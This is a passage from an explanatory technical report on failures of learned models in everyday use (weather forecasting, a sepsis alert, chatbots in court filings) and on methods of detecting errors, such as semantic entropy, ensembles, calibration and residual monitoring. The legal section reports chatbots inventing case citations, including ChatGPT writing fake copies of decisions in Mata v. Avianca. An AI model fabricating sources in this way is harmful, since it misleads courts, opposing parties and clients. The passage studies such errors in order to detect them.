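*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho are comparing early and late starts of vasopressin. Each hospital switches between the two strategies in a random order, and the main outcome is death within 28 days. The trial can measure whether starting earlier saves lives, because the recommended threshold depends on the hospital's current assignment and not on how ill the patient looks, but it does not test OVISS itself.

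## Observed failures of systems in everyday use

Systems in daily use make errors that researchers did not plan for in experiments. The harm these errors do depends on how soon someone notices them. There is enough evidence to compare three kinds of system: learned weather models, a sepsis alert in American hospitals, and chatbots that people use to write court documents.

| | Weather model | Sepsis alert | Chatbot used for a court filing |
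|---|---|---|---|
| How an error comes to light | Comparison with the weather that followed | Studies of patients' records | Someone looks up the citation |
| How long it takes | Days | Three years for the first version | Nearly six months in one recent case |
| Who bears the cost | People who relied on the forecast | Patients, and staff who answer false alarms | The other side, the court and the client |

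### Daily weather forecasts

A learned weather model is a dynamics model without actions. Its state consists of temperature, wind and other atmospheric quantities in each cell of a grid, and it forecasts several days ahead by rollout. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run such a model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based system, the IFS, since 25 February 2025. In July 2025 it added an ensemble version, which produces a set of forecasts for the same days whose spread indicates the uncertainty.

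ECMWF reports that both versions of AIFS are more accurate than their physics-based counterparts on most measures. It found that the ensemble version improves on its counterpart by up to 25 per cent, but does worse high in the atmosphere. A later upgrade added ocean waves, which AIFS predicts substantially better than the physics-based system several days ahead, according to AlphaGalileo's *Significant update to ECMWF’s key forecasting systems*.

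This is the best record in everyday use of any learned dynamics model discussed so far, but it comes from favourable conditions. The models train on decades of global data. Most start each forecast from a state that a physics-based system has estimated from new measurements, so they still depend partly on physics-based modelling.

After its launch, AIFS began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system, a problem ECMWF staff named "rain pox". ECMWF (2026) traced the blobs to a new version of the IFS, which had changed the soil-moisture values that AIFS receives as input. Rain makes soil wet, so the two occur together in past data, and AIFS had learned to predict rain from wet soil. Those predictions became unreliable when the soil values changed for a reason unrelated to rain. ECMWF corrected the inputs and retrained the model with less weight on soil moisture.

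ECMWF publishes lists of known faults for both systems. Its evaluation team has also found false snowfall in the AIFS ensemble, and ECMWF acknowledges that AIFS underestimates some types of extreme weather.

### Hurricanes and heat records

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained the weather model FourCastNet on data without any category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones. The retrained model could not forecast category 5 storms accurately, but an average score would not have revealed this failure because its accuracy for global weather hardly changed. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, which suggests that it had learned from storms elsewhere.

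*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by a larger margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. This doesn't contradict the removal test, which concerned storms stronger than any in the training data. The newer models' training data still included strong cyclones, and the storms they were tested on were like those of past decades.

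A similar dispute concerns forecasts of record-breaking weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported in 2026 that three learned models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, compared with a physics-based forecast, and that the errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken. Two groups replied in October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* and Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues in *Beyond the record*.

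Both argue that the comparison was unfair. Each of the three models gives a single forecast, and training on squared error pushes it towards the mean of the possible outcomes, as in the earlier potassium example. If nine of ten equally likely outcomes are 38 °C and one is 43 °C, the mean is 38.5 °C, and that forecast will not show that a record of 40 °C might be broken. A physics-based run follows one possible course of the weather and can reach the extreme. Also, if researchers select only the days that turned out extreme, even a perfect forecast of the mean will look too low.

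Both groups therefore tested learned ensembles on the weather of 2022. Wessel and colleagues found that 39 to 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead it forecast, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for Google's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction cut the physics-based figure to 9 to 16 per cent, but the learned models still did better on scores that also count false alarms. In London in July 2022, the temperature exceeded every physics-based forecast issued 12 hours earlier.

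All the ensembles did worse when checked against weather station measurements. The physics-based ensemble missed 62 to 63 per cent of records entirely, and the learned ones missed 50 to 52 per cent. This may be partly because a grid cell is more than 20 kilometres wide, while a thermometer measures the temperature at one spot.

Van Velthoven and colleagues found that learned ensembles did better than the physics-based ensemble for heat and cold, but the results for wind were mixed, and one of the four learned models did worse throughout. Two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 21 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble on heat records, but about 99 per cent of that gain came from cases in which no record fell, mostly because it gave less probability to records that did not happen. On the records that did happen, its forecasts were 3 per cent worse. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but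 performance on actual records matters more to someone who needs a warning of unprecedented heat.

The ranking also depends on which data researchers treat as the truth. They usually score forecasts against reconstructions of the weather, which combine measurements with a physics-based model. Wessel and colleagues compared two of these reconstructions for 2022. One contained 622,799 cases of record heat and the other 795,818, counted by grid cell and time, and only 317,268 cases appeared in both. Some rankings reversed when they switched between the two. Errors in weather forecasts become apparent quickly, but their size is less clear for extremes.

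### The missing butterfly effect

In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow quickly and eventually change large weather patterns (the butterfly effect). When Selz and Craig very slightly altered the starting state in several learned models, the models did not reproduce this growth. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) repeated the test on four recent models. Errors spread to larger scales over time, as they should, but very small errors still grew too slowly at first.

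For tiny differences in starting values, the stretch factor L in the compounding-error bound is too low in these weather models. A low L keeps a rollout stable, but the real atmosphere is still sensitive to those differences. Forecasters who nudge the starting values to see how much the forecast changes would therefore underestimate its uncertainty.

A learned ensemble can still give reliable probabilities, because its spread can come from random variation that the model learned in training. In Wessel's test, the number of heat records in 2022 was within about 3 per cent of the number expected from WeatherNext 2's probabilities.

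Two of the models that failed Selz and Craig's test, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, rival or outperform physics-based systems on standard benchmarks, according to Van Velthoven and colleagues. A model can therefore forecast well while getting the physics in that test wrong, much as Vafa's transformer predicted orbits without representing gravity.

### A sepsis alert in hundreds of hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model scores a hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. It does not predict the patient's next state or compare possible treatments, so it is not a full dynamics model and cannot produce rollouts.

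Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients*, published by Wong, Otles and colleagues in 2021, tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan. It found an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Results from outside tests have ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. One suspected cause of the poor results is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert after that point adds little.

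Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that this version trains on each hospital's own records and uses a newer clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The second row of the table is for alert thresholds that catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

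| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, agree with the outside test. But most alerts are still false. To catch one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. The test also left out 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases at each site, because these patients met the criteria in their first hour, before the blood count the model needs was available.

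As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one. The study did not measure whether either version saves lives.

### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

Unlike a weather forecast, a prediction about a patient can change the outcome, because doctors act on it. If a model warns that a patient is heading for sepsis, a doctor treats the infection at once and the patient recovers, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. A dynamics model that takes the treatment as input has an advantage here, because an analyst can rerun it with the treatment the patient actually received.

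An alert can also help produce the diagnosis it predicted. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection, and an alert could prompt those orders. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. However, sepsis rates at the four health systems did not change noticeably when they introduced the new version, and all four had already been using alerts from the old one.

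A more dangerous case is a forecast that comes true because doctors withhold treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. The hospital uses a model to predict who will live for six months and treats only those with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they don't get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it.

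The paper gives no patient numbers for this example, so suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour. Suppose also that radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20 to 40 per cent for fast-growing tumours and makes no difference for slow-growing ones.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after six months, fast-growing | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
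| Alive after six months, slow-growing | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die under the new rule, yet the AUC rises, because the model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do worse and the rule widened the gap in outcomes between them and other patients. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a rise in AUC after launch can mean either benefit or harm, depending on which patients the hospital treated before.

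Checking calibration would reveal the problem in this example, since the model predicts 40 per cent survival for fast-growing tumours but only 20 per cent of these patients survive. But good calibration does not prove that a model is useful. The paper shows that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it, their new decisions have not changed the outcomes it predicts. The proofs cover a simple setting, in which the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one and the model distinguishes two groups of patients.

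This problem distorts the hospital's check of the model after launch, and it can occur even when the forecast is entirely correct for past patients. Confounding instead distorts what a model learns from past records.

### Invented cases in court filings

Citing a case does not affect whether it exists, so a false citation cannot change the fact that proves it wrong. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. According to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), most involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

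In the best-known case, Mata v. Avianca, the plaintiff's lawyers in a suit against an airline cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the plaintiff's lawyers submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) records that the judge fined them and their firm $5,000 in June 2023.

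Opposing lawyers often find the fake citations, and judges sometimes do, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). People who did not use the chatbot therefore bear the cost of checking first, though some recover it later. An Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations. Opponents can also miss fake citations. In the California case Noland v. Land of the Free, the other side learned of them only after the court raised them, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*.

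In a recent English case, a fake citation went unnoticed for more than five months. On 21 April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue the prosecution of a child, and the written decision referred three times to a ruling that does not exist. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The child's lawyers found the error after receiving the document on 7 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026). The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI response during an internet search. The High Court ruled that the error had not affected the outcome. The prosecution service had already put a fictitious case before that court at least once (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*).

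The number of cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin's database has 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline, and doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered".

Part of the decline may come from delays in recording cases. The database held 712 cases in late December 2025 and has grown by about 1,620 since, but the four quarterly figures add up to only 1,390. The remaining 230 or so are apparently older cases that Charlotin found later, and the counts for the latest quarters may rise in the same way.

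Evidence about the models themselves is mixed. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting tasks. About 25 per cent of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate was 1.2 per cent for the best GPT-4o version of 2024, but 6.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document and less famous cases, which take longer to check. The experiment included no models from 2026, so it cannot rule out Charlotin's explanation for this year's decline.

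The errors may also be getting harder to notice. Hicks describes AI-written briefs with two kinds of error that a reader will miss by checking only that the case exists. Some cite real decisions for points the decisions do not make, and others rely on rulings that a higher court has set aside.

### Why the error rates cannot be compared

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* calculates that about one in 41,000 American court cases since January 2023 has a documented AI hallucination. That rate includes cases in which nobody used AI and omits hallucinations that nobody caught. Nobody knows how many cases involve chatbots or what share of hallucinations courts catch. If people used chatbots in one case in a hundred, the rate among those cases would be about one in 400. If courts also caught only one hallucination in ten, it would be about one in 40, a thousand times the calculated rate.

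The sepsis study covers a known number of patients, but at only four health systems. Its definition of sepsis excludes patients whom staff never treated for it, so a case that both the alert and the doctors missed does not count as a miss. Weather forecasts come closest to a complete count, because forecasting centres can score every forecast, whether or not anyone complained about it. The evidence on the most extreme events is still thin. Van Velthoven and colleagues had only 28 cases, counted by grid cell and time, in which heat exceeded the old record by a very wide margin.

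The three systems also make different kinds of errors. A forecast can be two degrees too low, an alert can be one of thirty false alarms, and a citation can be invented. Their error counts therefore do not show whether dynamics models or language models fail more often.

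## Verification by measuring a model's own uncertainty

People found the errors described in the last section by comparing a model's output with something outside it, such as the weather that followed or a court's records. A warning based on the model alone could come before a doctor gives the dose or a lawyer files the brief. Researchers have tried to get such warnings by running one model several times, comparing several models, and training a model to attach a probability to its own output.

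### Semantic entropy

If a user asks a language model ten times for Einstein's birthday, it should give the same date every time. For the town councillor, it may give ten different dates. Comparing the answers word by word would exaggerate the spread, because "14 March" and "the 14th of March" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy therefore groups the answers by meaning first. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. With pᵢ for the share of answers in group i,

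semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Suppose ten answers split into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). It ranges from 0 when all ten answers match to 2.30 when all ten differ. A system can decline to answer when the entropy is above a set threshold. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) gives the full formula, which adds up the model's probabilities for the answers in each group. Counting answers approximates this for models whose probabilities are hidden.

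*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks. Its average AUC for detecting wrong answers was 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing. Entropy without grouping scored 0.69, and the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was true scored 0.70. The models, such as LLaMA 2, are several generations old.

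Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may simply mention different facts. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, they then generated questions it would answer and sampled new answers.

The grouping can go wrong when answers differ in how specific they are. When asked for the launch date of a television service, a model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The program treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged a confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues reserve the word "confabulation" for false answers that change at random from run to run, and they state that semantic entropy is not suited to errors a model makes consistently.

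The method takes a lot of computation because it always requires several answers, as *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. To reduce the computation, that paper suggests running the finished answer through a separate open model and measuring the entropy of its token probabilities. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy probes, which are intended to maintain detection quality with less computation. One module of *SelfCheck-Eval* still samples several answers but compares word frequencies instead of meanings. This comparison can miss a difference that depends on one common word, such as "not".

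In long answers, a model's measured uncertainty becomes a weaker sign of error after the first mistake. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the semantic entropy of false claims by four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Entropy was 28 to 34 per cent lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a series. The follow-on claims outnumbered the first ones by 10,900 to 2,858. A likely reason for the lower entropy is that the first false claim has become part of the text the model continues.

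### Repeated sampling of video models

A program can also sample a dynamics model repeatedly. If six of ten forecasts put a patient's potassium in the normal range, three above it and one below it, the entropy across the three ranges is again 0.90 nats. Hansen and Wang measure a similar signal, the spread between repeated predictions.

Videos have no such ready-made ranges. Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025), in *How Confident are Video Models?*, developed a method called S-QUBED for models that turn a written request into a video:

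1. A language model expands a request, such as "a cat doing something", into ten more detailed prompts.
2. The video model generates ten videos from each prompt.
3. Other networks convert the prompts and videos into lists of numbers that are close together when the content is similar, and a program calculates an entropy from their spread.

The spread among the prompts measures how vague the request is. The spread among videos from the same prompt is meant to measure the video model's lack of knowledge. S-QUBED adds the two to get total uncertainty. Strictly, the sum is the joint entropy of prompts and videos, so it counts differences between prompts even if they lead to the same video.

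The researchers tested S-QUBED on one model, Cosmos-Predict2. Higher uncertainty went with lower accuracy in both video collections they used. The link was statistically significant at the 99 per cent level for Panda-70M but only at the 89.9 per cent level for VidGen-1M, below the customary 95. These levels do not measure how strong the link is.

Mei and colleagues compared four accuracy measures on ten prompts that people had ranked by vagueness, and chose the only one that fell significantly as vagueness rose. That choice may have helped the result. The method also needs 100 videos per request. The experiment used text requests rather than actions, so it does not show whether S-QUBED can detect a wrong forecast of an action's effects.

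### Noise and lack of knowledge

Forecasts from a single model can vary because similar patients respond differently or because the training data contained few such patients. An ensemble can separate the two causes if each of its models predicts an average and a variance. Then

total variance = average of the models' variances + variance of the models' averages.

The first term estimates noise, and the second, the disagreement, estimates lack of knowledge. Here are two invented patients, with spreads given as standard deviations:

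| | Average forecasts of five models | Spread within each model | Spread between models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 4.8, 4.8, 4.8, 4.8, 4.8 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Patient B | 4.0, 4.4, 4.8, 5.2, 5.6 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The forecasts for both patients have the same total uncertainty. More records of patients like B should bring the models closer together, but more records of patients like A would not change the spread. A doctor might order an extra blood test for either patient, but only B's forecast is a reason to collect more training data.

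Some of the penalties and halting rules described earlier for training agents also rely on disagreement. Those methods mostly used models that predict physical quantities directly. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) examined a widely used type of model that predicts compressed codes learned from images. Rollouts that started from an unfamiliar state tended to drift towards familiar codes, and the ensemble's disagreement then shrank even though the forecast was still far from what the simulator did. Similarly, a forecast for a patient with failing kidneys could drift towards the course of a typical patient, on which all five models agree. The paper describes the drift itself as an observation, not a definitive finding.

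In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), disagreement among five predictors had a rank correlation of 0.68 with their error when the actions resembled those of a policy trained for the task. With random actions, which the training data covered least, the correlation was only 0.03.

### A slippery floor

In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested whether disagreement rises when the physics changes. In their simulated task, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. Three models predicted the next image code, and a separate program converted the codes into block positions so the researchers could measure errors in pixels.

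Under familiar conditions, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the error one step ahead. In rollouts, the correlation fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step. The researchers then changed the physics partway through a run while the models continued to receive real images. The table compares each of these runs with one that was identical except for the change.

| Change | Error in block position | Disagreement |
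|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 times | 0.77 times |
| Higher friction between pusher and block | 1.45 times | 1.07 times |
| Sudden shove, at that step | 11.2 times | 1.00 times |

Two steps after the shove, when the displaced block had become visible in the input, disagreement fell to 0.74 times its usual level. A lighting change that did not affect the physics raised it to 1.13 times that level.

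The training data contained only one level of friction, so the models could fit it without learning how friction affects movement. They also made almost no use of the block's past motion, the only clue that the floor had changed. When Khan and Šiljak removed that motion from the input, the prediction error changed by at most a few per cent, even on the slippery floor. Because the models barely used this clue, it could not make their predictions disagree. Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that a more varied ensemble would help, and suggest models that infer friction from how objects respond.

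The experiment covered one task, and the three models trained for only about 5 per cent as many steps as the published model they copied. Better training could change how often an alarm goes off. But the published model also ignored the block's motion, so weak training doesn't explain that part of the result. Disagreement kept growing over 50-step rollouts under familiar conditions, so the shrinkage that Berger and colleagues found does not occur in every kind of world model.

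### Several language models as an ensemble

Training five copies of a large language model to compare them would cost about five times as much as training one. Sampling one copy repeatedly costs less, but every sample comes from the same learned parameters. A practical substitute is comparing models from different companies, which helps only if the models make different mistakes.

Different language models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got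 wrong. More accurate models had more errors in common.

A majority vote can therefore be worse than a single good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

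Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If one model accepts 10 per cent of false claims, another accepts 5 per cent, and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim in 0.5 per cent of cases. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this shared rate to 2.5 per cent. The shared rate cannot exceed 5 per cent, the error rate of the better model.

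Across 15 open models and five datasets, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Probes, small classifiers trained to judge claims from the models' internal activity, also made some of the same errors. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of probe, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind, the rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. A more accurate second model may therefore be a better choice than one from a different family.

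Gorbett and colleagues also detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. The check misses pairs of models that accept the false statement and reject the true one. It has no direct counterpart for a dynamics model that returns one potassium level, since a single number cannot be both above and below 5.5.

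### Training a model to give its confidence

Ensembles also take a lot of computation for video models, which often have billions of parameters. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces C3, a method for training a video model to estimate its own accuracy. The video model predicts what a robot's camera will see after a series of actions. A small additional network takes the video model's internal activity as input and estimates, for each part of the predicted frame, the probability q that the error is below a chosen limit.

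One way to train this network is to minimise (q − y)², where y is 1 if that part was accurate and 0 if it was not. On average, this penalty is lowest when q equals the probability that the part is accurate. For example, if parts of a certain kind are accurate 70 per cent of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 for q = 0.7, 0.25 for q = 0.5 and 0.30 for q = 1.

C3 displays the result as a coloured map over the video. In one test, the model generated a green object from nowhere in the robot's gripper, and the map marked that area as uncertain. On 83 test recordings from the DROID robot dataset, the confidence estimates differed from the share of accurate parts by about 7 percentage points on average.

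A well-calibrated confidence map can still fail to show where the errors are. If 90 per cent of parts are accurate, a network that outputs 90 per cent everywhere is perfectly calibrated but cannot locate a single error. For two of C3's three versions, the correlation between confidence and error was between −0.15 and −0.37, so the map gave some information about where the errors were, but not much. The researchers also generated several videos from one model and used their spread as a low-compute approximation of an ensemble. In that comparison, the correlation with error was 0.42 for the spread and −0.36 for C3's confidence, but C3 needed only one video.

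The researchers also ran 50 trials on a real robot with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or attachments to the gripper. The average calibration gap was about 10 percentage points. These trials mostly changed how the scene looked, and the attachments were too light to noticeably alter the robot's movement. None included a change like the slippery floor. Mei and colleagues state that C3's theoretical guarantee holds only within the training distribution.

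### Confidence in language models

A language model can state a confidence in words, such as "I am 80 per cent sure". Kalai and colleagues' trial of February 2026 tested indirectly whether models can act on such a number. All four models scored below zero when a mistake lost them three points, so they got fewer than the 75 per cent of their answers right that they needed to score zero. Either their confidence was too high, or they did not use it to decide when to abstain. Some newer models, such as Gemini 4 Argon, abstain more reliably.

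Researchers can also read a model's confidence from the probabilities of the tokens it produces, which may differ from the confidence it would state. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on about 22,000 factual questions. They compared each base model with a version its developers had trained further to follow instructions.

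The average calibration gap was between 2 and 10 percentage points for the base models and between 26 and 40 for the instruction-tuned versions. When the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B gave an answer with an average token probability of at least 95 per cent, it was wrong about a quarter of the time, whereas a calibrated model would be wrong at most 5 per cent of the time. Part of the difference between the base and instruction-tuned models came from the chat format, but even with plain prompts, the instruction-tuned versions made at least four times as many confident errors as the base models.

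C3's gaps of 7 and 10 points look much better, but its developers trained it specifically for calibration, and many parts of a frame are easy to predict, so the comparison doesn't show that video models are inherently better calibrated. Language models also contain internal signals that can help identify their errors. Huang and colleagues found that simple classifiers trained on activations from the middle layers of versions of Mistral-7B could separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.81.

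### When the models agree and are wrong

Suppose five models forecast a patient's potassium at 4.1, 4.2, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2, but the true level will be 6.0. The forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.07, while their average is wrong by 1.88. This can happen if all five models learned from the same records and those records did not include kidney function. A halting rule based on disagreement would allow the dose. Similarly, if a language model gives the same false birthday ten times, the semantic entropy of its answers is zero. Asked for a video of "Jeff Einstein", the video model Cosmos-Predict2 showed Albert Einstein. If it did so every time, S-QUBED would measure little spread.

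In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, the disagreement alarm missed almost all the errors on the slippery floor. They had set it to go off in 5 per cent of runs in which nothing changed, but it went off in only 2 per cent of runs on the slippery floor and 3 per cent of runs after the shove.

Huang and colleagues' counts imply that 5 to 16 per cent of the instruction-tuned language models' wrong answers had an average token probability of at least 95 per cent. When the researchers sampled new answers, about 68 per cent of these confident errors persisted in Mistral-7B and 72 per cent in Qwen3-8B. The right answer appeared in at most about 7 per cent of the new samples. Among confident answers, checking whether ten samples agreed was hardly better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.54 and 0.52.

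They also report that semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.78 for base models but 0.51 for instruction-tuned ones. Farquhar and colleagues reached 0.79 with instruction-tuned models, so the low figure may reflect a focus on confident answers rather than a general failure of the method.

The escape rates for the two kinds of model are not comparable. Khan and Šiljak chose changes in physics that their models had never encountered, while Huang and colleagues used ordinary quiz questions and fairly small models.

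Trained detectors catch some shared errors, but they work less well on unfamiliar material. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out false claims among those that two language models both accepted. Its AUC was 0.82 on the kinds of claims it was trained on and 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets.

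## Verification against observations, rules and sources

Checking a model's output against outside evidence can catch errors that consistent outputs hide, but only when such evidence is available. For example, a blood test would expose a wrong potassium level that several dynamics models agree on, and the official register would expose a false birthday that a language model keeps repeating.

### The next observation

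The simplest way to check a forecast is to wait for the outcome and calculate the residual, which is the difference between the observed and predicted states. In residual monitoring, a program does this after every step and raises an alarm if the residual is unusually large. The program also starts each new forecast from the latest measurement instead of the previous prediction, so errors do not build up over several steps.

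Suppose the model predicts a potassium of 3.4 and the laboratory measures 3.6. The residual is 0.2, and treatment continues. If the laboratory measures 5.0, the residual is 1.6, and the doctor should find out why the two values differ before giving another dose.

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) monitors robots this way. It tracks errors in both the predicted observations and the predicted reward, because observations alone do not show whether a change affects the task and the reward may reveal a change only late.

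The disagreement alarm in Khan and Šiljak's experiment did not detect the slippery floor. Residual monitoring could have detected it, because the next camera image shows where the block actually went.

A laboratory mistake, a blocked drip or a failing kidney can each produce a large residual, so the residual alone is not enough to identify the cause. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) separates some causes for robots that do not carry out commands exactly. After each step, a program calculates what the world model would have predicted if the robot had executed a distorted version of the command. Such a distortion can shift the residual only in certain directions, whereas model errors can shift it in any direction. If the residual fits a distortion, the program estimates the distortion's size and adjusts later commands to cancel it. The medical equivalent would be to rerun the forecast with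 half the dose to see whether a blocked drip explains the residual.

Residuals can also correct later forecasts. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) feeds each observed error into the next prediction, every 0.75 seconds. In one simulated kitchen task, the typical residual late in a run was 4.89 with the camera moved and 3.56 with the robot's starting position changed. *EMPIRIC* (2026) checks outcomes instead of raw numbers. Its planner lists what should be true after each action, such as two glued blocks rising together. If the blocks separate, the robot stops, and the planner can revise its plan or its model.

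All these checks come after the action. The dose has already been given by the time the residual of 1.6 is computed, so the method protects best where measurements are frequent and a single step does little damage. It also tests only the forecast for the dose given, leaving those for other doses unchecked.

Most text has no such scheduled check. Later events won't contradict a false date of birth, so somebody has to decide to look it up. A language model's output does have a residual when it predicts an imminent event, such as the result of a command that an agent is about to run. However, a dynamics model's forecast of a diagnosis in ten years can only be checked far too late to help the patient.

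### An interval from 99 past errors

Conformal prediction uses past residuals to put a margin around the next forecast before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a hospital has 99 forecasts for patients who were not in the training data, together with the laboratory results. To build a 90 per cent interval, a program does the following:

1. It calculates the size of each of the 99 errors.
2. It sorts them from smallest to largest.
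3. It takes the 90th smallest, say 0.7.
4. It adds and subtracts this margin, so a new forecast of 4.6 becomes an interval from 3.9 to 5.3.

The proof assumes that the 99 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than 0.7.

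*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) gives the general rule. For an allowed miss rate α, rank the n past errors from smallest to largest, and the margin is the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A 99 per cent interval from the same 99 errors would use the largest one. A 99.9 per cent interval would need at least 999 past cases.

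The method doesn't assume the model is accurate, and a bad model gets a wide interval. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) tested a version on medical measurements such as the volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain. The intervals contained the true values about as often as intended and were wider for forecasts further ahead.

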